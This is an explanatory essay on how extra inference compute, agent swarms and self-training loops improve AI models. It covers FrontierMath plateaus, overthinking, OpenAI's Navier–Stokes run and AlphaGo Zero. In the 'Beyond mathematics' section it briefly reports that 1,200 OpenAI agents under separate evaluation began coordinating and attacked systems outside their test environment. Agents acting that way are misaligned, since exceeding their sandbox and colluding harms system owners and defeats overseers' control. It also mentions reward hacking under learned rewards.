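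In reasoning models, extra tokens seem to substitute for training compute at a similar rate. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, although the article gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25. The difference in inference compute may be smaller than either figure, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token.

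The rate also varies between tasks. OpenAI released two open models together in 2025, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. On a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that each extra token helped the larger model about five times as much as the smaller one. The smaller model gained more than the larger only on easier tests. Search may therefore be a poor substitute for training when problems are harder, which is where people would most like to use it.

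### Why logarithmic gains count as bounded

If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the score s depends on the logarithm of the compute C:

s = a + b · log₁₀ C

Suppose a model's score s depends on compute C as s = a + b log₁₀(C), where a is the score with one unit of compute and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. Solving for compute gives C = 10^((s − a)/b), so steady gains in score require exponential growth in spending. If a model scores 40% at $1 per question and gains ten points with each tenfold increase, a score of 70% would cost $1,000 per question, and 90% would cost $100,000.

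These gains grow logarithmically with compute, so they have no fixed ceiling and are "bounded" only by budgets. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), which points out that OpenAI's charts for o1 show this pattern. When a method needs exponentially more resources, computer scientists usually take it as a sign that the method is working by brute force, trying one possibility after another.

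Ord applies the same criticism to training. In OpenAI's early scaling experiments, halving a model's prediction error took about a million times as much compute, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as much as its predecessor. Those models were still great improvements because companies could increase their spending so much. Progress can be rapid despite poor returns per unit of compute, as long as companies can keep increasing their spending in this way.

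Higher spending doesn't always mean poor returns. A person needs about twice as long for a task that is twice as long. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt expects the cost of using a model to rise in proportion to task length at first. Beyond some length, the model needs more and more compute for each further gain. More capable models reach that point later. Rising costs are therefore evidence for the bounded view only if they grow faster than the amount of work.

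### Where recent models level off

The share of problems a model solves can grow even more slowly than the logarithm of the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points to the share solved at least once, and later doublings added 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5. If gains kept shrinking at that pace, the share would level off below 50%.

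The researcher then picked ten unsolved problems and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. This rules out the possibility that many of the unsolved problems only needed a few more tries, but GPT-5 might still solve some of them very rarely. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem in one of every 1,024 attempts on average. If all ten problems had been like that, there would still have been a 38% chance that all 1,000 extra attempts failed.

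Errors in the answer key may also have contributed to the plateau, since extra attempts don't help a model match a wrong answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, compared with Epoch AI's original estimate of 7%. Not every error would have made a problem impossible to solve, so the size of this effect is unclear.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the broadest recent measurements. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic took five tests with far larger budgets than usual. They could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and summarised their earlier work when it grew too long for the context window. In half the runs, they were told whether each answer was right. Because the budgets grew by very different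 factors, the last column converts each gain to a rate per tenfold increase.

| Test | Usual budget → larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
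| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores look flat because the token budget grew by less than half. All six models were still improving when their tokens ran out. On HealthBench, even 625 times as many tokens produced almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise (±11.0 points) because the test used only twelve problems.

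The scores also overstate the models' ability somewhat, because they count a task as solved if any submission was right, even when the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't. A reliable verifier thus added about as much to the gain as the extra thinking did by itself.

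### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More attempts can't lower coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, but a longer chain of thought can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) controlled the length of models' reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever they tried to finish early and cutting them off at a fixed limit. Longer reasoning corrected more answers than it spoiled up to about 7,000 tokens, after which the reverse was true. The reversal came sooner on easier problems.

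Simple arithmetic explains why easy problems suffer first. Let a be the share of answers that are right at some moment, u the chance that further thinking corrects a wrong one, and v the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy changes by

(1 − a)u − av

If further thinking corrects a wrong answer with probability u = 10% and spoils a right one with probability v = 5%, it helps while accuracy is below 67% and hurts above it. A model that starts at 90% has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. The chance of correction probably also falls as thinking goes on, because the model finds the easy mistakes first. As a result, accuracy rises and then declines with more thinking. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that many studies have found this pattern.

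Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to small errors that accumulate from step to step, while *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes it to the limited capacity of the model's attention (the mechanism it uses to consult earlier text). The paper also cites work on the opposite fault, "underthinking", in which a model drops promising approaches too soon. In the cited work, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones because the model kept switching between ideas.

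The largest declines in accuracy come from tasks that researchers designed to produce them. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant probability puzzles. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 70% to 30% when there were five distractions.

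DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell with longer reasoning only when the model set its own reasoning length and Gema and colleagues compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning directly, DeepSeek-R1 showed no such decline, although Claude Opus 4 still did. They also found that accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, so the problem doesn't affect every kind of task.

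Much of the lost accuracy may be recoverable. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compared models' usual scores with what they would score if stopped the first time they reached the right answer. The second score was higher, so the models had often found the right answer and then kept reasoning until they settled on a wrong one. But stopping a model at that point requires knowing that the answer is right, so it needs a verifier just as much as choosing among a hundred attempts does.

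### What an average score leaves out

These limits may matter less if the goal is something other than a high average score. A test gives a famous open problem the same weight as a routine exercise. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds once in a million times, a success costs $10,000 on average. That is far too much to pay for the answer to a homework question, but little for a theorem that mathematicians have wanted for decades. The 2026 runs with thousands of agents were aimed at rare, valuable successes like this. Ord also accepts that AI's effects on the world may grow much faster with compute than its test scores do.

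A search for rare correct answers needs an extremely good verifier. If only one answer in a million is correct, a verifier that wrongly accepts one in a million will be wrong about half the answers it accepts. Proof checkers meet this standard because they accept only valid proofs of the statement they are given. Epoch AI expected few economically important tasks to have checks this reliable and easy to run, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

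Combining imperfect checks can help elsewhere. In the earlier example, with p = 0.1% and f = 1%, adding a second verifier with the same error rate would reduce false acceptances to one in 10,000 and raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 9% to 91%. This assumes the two verifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both are language models trained on similar text.

Better search methods can also help far more than extra compute. In the ten-step problem, where the model gets each step right half the time, checking only the final answer means making 1,024 complete attempts on average. With a reliable check after each step, the model would repeat only the failed steps and need about 20 steps in total. A better model also helps because it makes fewer errors that compound across steps. Improving the model, method or verifier therefore moves the point where extra search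 stops helping.

McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath, the two oldest models, including GPT-5, levelled off earliest, while newer ones generally kept improving with larger token budgets. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The newer models did better mostly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. Needing fewer tokens also helped, but only on some tests.

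Ruiloba Portilla found the same pattern across several years of model releases. Scores at a given number of tokens rose, and on most tests models could use more tokens before their scores stopped improving. However, the gain from each extra token showed no consistent trend, and performance levelled off in every half-year period. So far, larger searches have kept improving results only because developers also kept making better models to run them.

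Planning to sample many answers also changes how developers should train a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimized model size, amount of training text and number of attempts together, instead of fixing the model first. With many attempts, it is more efficient to train a smaller model on more text than the usual scaling laws recommend, because each attempt then takes less compute. Companies already seem to be moving that way. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 40% a year relative to the size those laws would suggest.

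## What have searches by thousands of agents achieved?

Most measurements of search use problems with known answers. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked together for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years. The run is strong evidence that very large searches can produce new knowledge, but weaker evidence about how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI was also using a new and much better model.

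### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time, despite the fluid's viscosity, which tends to smooth its motion. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or "blowup". No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations would stop describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, worth $1 million each. A proof of any one of four statements counts as a solution. Under statements A and B the flow stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down.

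OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the run. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set their new internal model to work on all the open ones, along with some problems they expected to be easier. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message one another. It asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to find one that blows up.

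The first success was on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions can blow up with no outside force. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful findings from each group and share them with the others. Partway through, they also switched to a further-trained version of the model.

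On 5 September the agents found a fluid flow that starts at rest and reaches infinite speed under a smooth outside force, which establishes statements C and D. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and shrinking as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite. The fluid's own motion had to produce the infinite speed, because an infinite outside force would have made the problem trivial. Enormous terms in the equations therefore had to cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

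GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Quanta Magazine, this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. OpenAI says the translation came after the agents had reached their solution, so during the search the agents probably relied mostly on their own judgement about which partial results were worth pursuing.

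The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages, or about 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent. OpenAI said the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million, several times the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

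### Did the search find the central idea?

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already been working on closely related problems for about a year, with help from Anthropic's language models. Scientific American reports that they took up an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had seen that one often-overlooked part of the equations might be enough to make solutions blow up. On 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up. They later published this proof along with proofs for two other fluid equations, and all three have Lean versions that anyone can check, according to The Next Web.

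OpenAI later realised that the rumour had been about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster alleges that the company took on Navier–Stokes after learning that the two had used a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of their work before it became public. It says that the proofs differ significantly, and that the Euler results also differ because the pair's flow needs an outside force. It says that de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

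The dispute matters here because a good hint can replace a huge amount of search. Suppose an agent has one chance in ten million of solving a problem unaided, but one in ten thousand if it knows which method to try. With the hint, 10,000 independent agents have a 63% chance of at least one success. Without it, they have a 0.1% chance, and it would take ten million agents to reach 63%. If the agents developed an idea that was already in circulation, their success is much weaker evidence of what search can discover.

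The agents could have had such a hint without anyone behaving badly. The rumour suggested that some of these problems were within reach, and the stored internet may have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier papers. The agents' Euler result is the best evidence of originality, because a blowup with no outside force is a stronger result than one that needs a force. The agents also solved Navier–Stokes within days, when Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved only the Euler problem. Search therefore did at least a lot of difficult development, but the public evidence doesn't settle where the central idea came from.

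### How much is another agent worth?

In autumn 2026, Ord, who had argued that the gains from search are bounded, turned to groups of cooperating agents, or "swarms". Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 475*. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well. Each agent in the swarm therefore wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four worked at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

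Increasing the number of agents tenfold was worth as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. In general, if n agents each write T tokens, they do as well as one agent that writes

n^λ · T

Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, and use it to describe how research teams become less efficient as they grow. If λ were 1, a swarm would use its tokens as efficiently as a single agent, and if it were 0, extra agents would add nothing. Ord's range of three to five implies a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7. A swarm of n agents needs n^(1−λ) times as many tokens in total to match a single agent, so four agents need twice as many when λ is 0.5.

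| Agents | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens | Total tokens needed to match one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 to 2.6 times | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 100 | 10 to 25 times | 4 to 10 times |
| 10,000 | 100 to 630 times | 16 to 100 times |

The last row goes far beyond a swarm of four, so it is only a rough guide. If the rule held, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would be equivalent to one agent working for one to six years.

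No existing agent could work that long without losing track of details. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has a context window of one million tokens, and beyond that it has to rely on summaries of its earlier work. Ord guesses that longer thinking helps somewhat less past this point, which could make swarms competitive even per token. But ten agents that each write 900,000 tokens can't read all of one another's work either, so they also have to exchange summaries, and it isn't clear which approach loses more information.

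Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly buy speed. On harder problems, Naam finds that their gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Ord sounds less pessimistic, having hoped for a lower λ because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely. The two views are more compatible than they look. If a model gains b points on a test with each tenfold increase in its tokens, a swarm of n agents gains

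b · λ · log₁₀ n

If b is 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, one agent with 10,000 times as many tokens would gain 40 points, while a swarm of 10,000 agents would gain 20 to 28. Adding agents has diminishing returns, as longer thinking does, but each tenfold increase adds fewer points.

OpenAI has not published a comparison with 100 or 1,000 agents using the same model, so the Navier–Stokes result doesn't refute Naam's argument. The company calls the model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and the Euler problem required only about 100 agents. Fewer agents might also have solved Navier–Stokes, given more time.

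### What limits parallel work

Agents that don't coordinate often repeat one another's work. If 100 agents each choose at random among 100 approaches, they will try about 63 of them on average. Some repetition is useful, since an agent can fail with a good approach, but much of it is waste. Epoch AI expects parallel agents to need coordination for this reason, and notes that they do better when they share what they learn. OpenAI reduced the overlap by giving groups different versions of the problem and encouraging them to try a variety of approaches.

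Agents that share their work also have to spend tokens reading each other's messages. If the 2.7 million Navier–Stokes messages averaged 100 tokens and every agent had read them all, each agent would have read 270 million tokens, about twenty times as many as it wrote. A large swarm therefore has to limit which messages each agent reads, or pass on summaries that may omit details another agent needs. OpenAI's agents sent only about one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so they must have done most of their work alone.

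Some steps also have to wait for others. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are complete. Whenever an agent runs out of steps that are ready, a coordinator starts a new agent on one that is. Suppose a task involves W hours of work in total, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes L hours. However well n agents cooperate, they need at least

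max(W/n, L)

hours. If a task has 1,000 hours of work and its longest chain takes 100, ten agents could finish in 100 hours at best, and 10,000 agents could do no better. Extra agents can still help if they find a shorter route, which is more likely in mathematics than in a project whose steps people have fixed in advance.

Chai scores each run by both the share of steps completed and the value of the best step. A search for a proof needs only one successful route, so thousands of failed attempts waste only compute. The first measure fits a software project better, because users need nearly all of its parts to work together.

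### More tokens and more human time

For long tasks, the realistic alternative to a larger search is often giving people more time. In another essay, Ord asks whether an AI benefits as much from ten times as many tokens as a person does from ten times as much time. The answer determines whether AI stays cheaper than people as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model can do a one-hour task for $1, a person costs $50 an hour, and the model's cost for a task that takes a person h hours is

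h^k dollars

If k is 1, the model benefits from more tokens as a person does from more time, and is always 50 times cheaper. If k is 1.5, the model becomes more expensive than a person on tasks longer than 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. If k is 2, people become cheaper after only 50 hours, though a cheaper model with a starting price of 10 cents would raise that to 500 hours. Greenblatt expects costs to rise in proportion to task length at first and then faster, which corresponds to a k that starts near 1 and increases.

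At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens per minute of human thought, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes correspond very roughly to 10,800 working years of 2,000 hours each. That equals 120 mathematicians working full-time for 90 years. Mathematicians may well have spent less time than that on the problem, so the agents may not have used their thinking very efficiently. But many of them explored in parallel and repeated one another's work, and a single long chain of thought might have needed far fewer tokens. The swarm's great advantage was that it took less than four days.

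### Beyond mathematics

Large swarms of agents have done impressive work outside mathematics, but so far mostly where results are easy to check. In one accidental case, OpenAI was evaluating 1,200 agents separately, but they began working together and attacked systems outside their test environment. Hacking, like mathematics, has results that are easy to check, since an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked.

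In a more ordinary example, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had a swarm of agents build a web browser from scratch. The agents ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code. When Cursor announced the project, it was failing its own automated checks and had no build instructions. The company fixed both problems within days, and Willison (2026) got the browser running. It could display Wikipedia and CNN, but Willison's demonstration with its developer, Wilson Lin, showed that its engine for JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages, did not yet work. Lin concedes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

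Cursor then had a newer swarm rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone. SQLite has a very large test suite, which agents can use to find exactly what they got wrong. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a blogger's notes on the experiment, points out that the approach depends on such tests and that most real work has no comparable tests.

In experimental science, ideas can be checked, but checking takes time and equipment. Clark quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who expect physical resources and testing to limit AI scientists more than a shortage of plausible ideas will. AI can do some of the testing. In a mostly automated laboratory, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded 45% of the time on 92 tasks such as preparing samples and running instruments. But a laboratory that can run ten experiments a day would need almost three years to try one from each of 10,000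 agents.

The Navier–Stokes agents made progress for days before Lean checked their proof, so a good model can apparently guide a long search by its own judgement. This gives some reason to expect swarms of agents to help with biology or business strategy. But in those fields, a persuasive mistake could go unnoticed throughout the search, and a company that adopts the wrong strategy may not find out for years.

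## Can a model learn from its own searches and so keep improving?

Search usually leaves the model unchanged, so an agent that spends a week on a proof will be no better at the next one unless someone gives it notes, and its owner has to use the extra compute again for every problem. A developer could make the gain last by alternating two steps. Amplification uses extra inference compute to improve a model's performance. Distillation then trains a new model to do directly what the old one could do only by searching. The new model can also search, starting from a higher level of ability, and the developer can repeat the process.

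How far this goes depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose search adds 200 points to a program's rating and distillation keeps half of them. If every round adds 100 points, ten rounds add 1,000. If each round adds only 80% as much as the one before, the total approaches

100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500

points and never passes it, however many rounds the developer runs.

Ord discusses the loop in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He credits the idea to a 2017 paper by Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber, and to Christiano, who proposed it independently that year as part of his work on AI safety. The loop's most famous success is AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017.

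### AlphaGo Zero's training run

AlphaGo Zero began with a neural network with random parameters. Given a board position, the network produced a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who would win. Silver and colleagues had the program play against itself, running a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations before each move. The network guided the search, but the search usually chose much better moves than the network would have chosen alone.

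The results of these searches became the training data. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search looks mostly at A to begin with, finds that it loses a group of stones, and turns to B. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations end up going through B and 300 through A, the search's own probabilities are 75% for B and 19% for A. Training adjusts the network towards those figures, so that it favours B immediately the next time. It also adjusts the forecast towards the actual result of the game. Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, training reduces

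(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's forecast, πₐ is the search's probability for move a, and pₐ is the network's. The improved network then guides the next searches, which find even better moves.

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The shorter run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After three hours the program played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of which groups of stones can survive. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The longer run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The program from that run won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but also learned from human games. AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals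 60–0 online.

Almost all of the computation in such a run goes into search. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the three-day run needed about 1.6 trillion simulations, while training processed 1.4 billion positions. That is roughly 1,100 simulations per training position.

Part of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee came from better network design rather than from the loop. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 rating points, and that merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. The finished program led AlphaGo Lee by about 1,450 points. However, every network in the comparison of designs learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, so the better designs still depended on data from the loop.

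According to Ord, the 40-day run ended at a plateau, where the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. Search still added more than 2,000 points to the finished program's rating, so it was still finding better moves than the network did, but the network had stopped learning from them. A loop of this kind can stall at distillation, where the network learns from the search, even while amplification, where search improves on the network, still works well.

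### What Go provides

Christiano describes the general version in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). A developer calls a weak model many times to reach a better decision, then trains the model to make that decision directly. Calling the improved model many times produces still better decisions, which become the new training target. Outside Go, the weak model might answer questions, and calling it many times might allow it to break a hard question into parts and answer each one.

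That description doesn't guarantee that the target moves in the right direction. A model and its longer deliberations could settle on the same mistake and keep reinforcing it. Commenters on the post point out that Go prevents this because every game eventually has a winner, even if both players move at random. The network's forecasts can therefore always be compared with a true result. A system that answers questions by consulting copies of itself has no such result to compare its answers with.

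Self-play also keeps the difficulty right. AlphaGo Zero always faced an opponent as strong as itself, so it had about an even chance of winning at every stage of training.

Searching during training may be less essential than these other conditions. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero by self-play with no search during training. It reached about the level of the original AlphaGo after five months on seven graphics processors. That hardware was too modest for a fair comparison of its training time with AlphaGo Zero's three days, but the result makes it less surprising that DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model without a search tree.

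### Reasoning models as teachers

For language models, Ord suggests starting with a model like GPT-4o, which answers immediately, and amplifying it into one that reasons at length, as o1 does. The developer would then train a new model to give the same final answers without the hidden reasoning. If this worked, the new model would be more capable than GPT-4o at the same cost per answer. Each round of amplification and training might take much less time than a new pre-training run.

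Searches could also supply text for pre-training. Developers seem to be short of good text, even though the indexed web holds about 30 times as much unused text as a model like GPT-4 needs. Ord quotes court documents from a case against Meta that describe LibGen, a library of pirated books, as "essential" for matching the best models. A reasoning model could write many proofs and programs, and the developer could keep the ones that pass a check. The model could also draft many essays, edit them over several rounds and keep the most original, although there would be no check to verify their quality.

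In a January 2025 comment on the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that much of the purpose of reasoning models was already to produce training data. Gwern suggested that every problem o1 solves can help to train o3. If o1 reaches the answer after many false starts, the developer can cut them and train the next model on what remains. Suppose a successful chain of thought runs to 10,000 tokens, of which 9,000 are false starts. A model that learns to go straight to the answer needs only 1,000 tokens and can use the other 9,000 on something harder.

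Gwern relied partly on Jones's results for Hex, where more search helps at first, but the gains soon level off and further progress needs a better network. A laboratory might therefore gain more by training on its searches than by selling them. If a model costs 1,000 times the usual amount to run, its developer can keep it private and distil it until a better model costs 100 times as much as usual, then ten times, and eventually less than usual. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro at all.

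Gwern also speculated that OpenAI's staff felt they had "broken out" and were close to AI that could improve itself, with DeepSeek left to "chase their tail lights". DeepSeek published its own reasoning model the same month. People replying to Gwern had predicted that competitors would catch up, since they could hire OpenAI's staff or train on its models' answers.

Some evidence also suggests keeping the false starts, since Gandhi and colleagues' small model learned number puzzles better from examples that included dead ends. But they trained it only on puzzle examples, while a large language model's pre-training data includes many corrections.

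Ord says it is "not at all clear" that repeatedly training a language model on the results of its own searches would keep improving it. The gains might level off after a few rounds, each new model might need many more parameters to absorb what the last one found, or the engineering might take years. Ord mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained o3 using many runs of o1, but OpenAI has not published a full account of how it trained either model.

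### Finding problems that still teach something

One reader asked Gwern where a model would get feedback in areas other than simple programming and formal proofs. Another suggested judging a book summary by how easily someone could reconstruct the book from it, and a fusion reactor simulator by how well its predictions match a real reactor. The simulator is a good example of something hard to build but easy to check. The test for summaries is weaker, because a summary would score higher for including details that no reader needs.

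*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) observes that research on reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly trains and tests models in domains where answers can be checked. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes the difficulty of moving beyond these domains: fixed rules can't judge complex tasks, but learned or hand-designed rewards tend to invite reward hacking.

A faulty verifier does more damage when a model trains repeatedly on its own search results than in a single search, because the verifier's mistakes become training data. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right, 5% are wrong but pass the verifier, and 85% fail it. A new model that perfectly imitates the passing answers will be right 67% of the time, up from 10%. All of its answers will pass, including the third that are wrong, so another round with the same verifier won't improve the model further.

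In many subjects, extra reasoning may also produce little improvement for the model to learn from. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Prompting models to reason in writing helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Models trained to reason may benefit in more subjects than models that are only prompted to.

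Checkable problems also wear out. GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, has the model try each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, there is nothing to reinforce. With eight attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

When a model is trained by comparing its attempts at a problem, it learns only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% when p is 50%, but under 8% when p is 1% or 99%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. The most useful problems are therefore the ones the model solves about half the time, and training on them soon makes them too easy. Go players who improve together remain evenly matched,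 but a language model needs a supply of new and harder problems.

Computers may also be able to write the exercises. *ReSyn* (2026) trains models in automatically generated environments, where each question comes with a verifier that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This could provide as many exercises as anyone wants, but they would help only if the skills models learned from them carried over to problems people care about.

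*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, addresses the shortage of ordinary text instead. Given a fixed amount of human writing, Yang's model generated extra text for its own pre-training and improved, without learning from an existing chatbot. Yang calls the thesis "a small step". The improvement would continue only if each new model wrote better text than its predecessor, or at least text that taught its successor something new.

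### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

In reinforcement learning on chains of thought, a model already learns from its own successful attempts, much as it would learn from its own searches. The results are therefore some of the best available evidence on whether models can keep learning from their own searches.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that were previously beyond it. They compared the share of problems that open models with up to 32 billion parameters solved at least once in a given number of attempts, before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics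 test, the largest original model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 60% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt at each, the average success rate rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one solves only A. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern as training progressed. The success rate for single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

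Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for 25 school mathematics problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, and 24 of the problems had at least one chain with sound reasoning. In programming, a model is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The researchers also tried six versions of reinforcement learning, which made little difference. Letting the trained model choose its words more randomly recovered only some of the lost coverage.

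On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites work by Morris and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. A loop built on this kind of training would approach the original model's coverage and then stop improving.

That ceiling may be much higher than it sounds, however. Suppose a task has ten steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will complete the task 35% of the time. Training has only made the individual steps more reliable, yet anyone who watched the original model try the task 256 times would conclude that it couldn't do it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random text would contain the right answer, so what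 a model can "already" do depends on how many attempts it gets. Their results come mostly from self-contained exercises and may be weak evidence about work that takes days. The results also don't settle whether much more training would eventually push a model past its original coverage.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a different kind of training can extend a model's coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in a given number of attempts. The training uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of the model's coverage, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning to make the new methods reliable. Coverage at 256 attempts and single-attempt scores both rose in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The new methods came from the teacher, though, so this doesn't show that a model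 can extend its own coverage. The evidence that a model can keep improving by learning from its own searches would be stronger if the teacher were the same model with far more inference compute.

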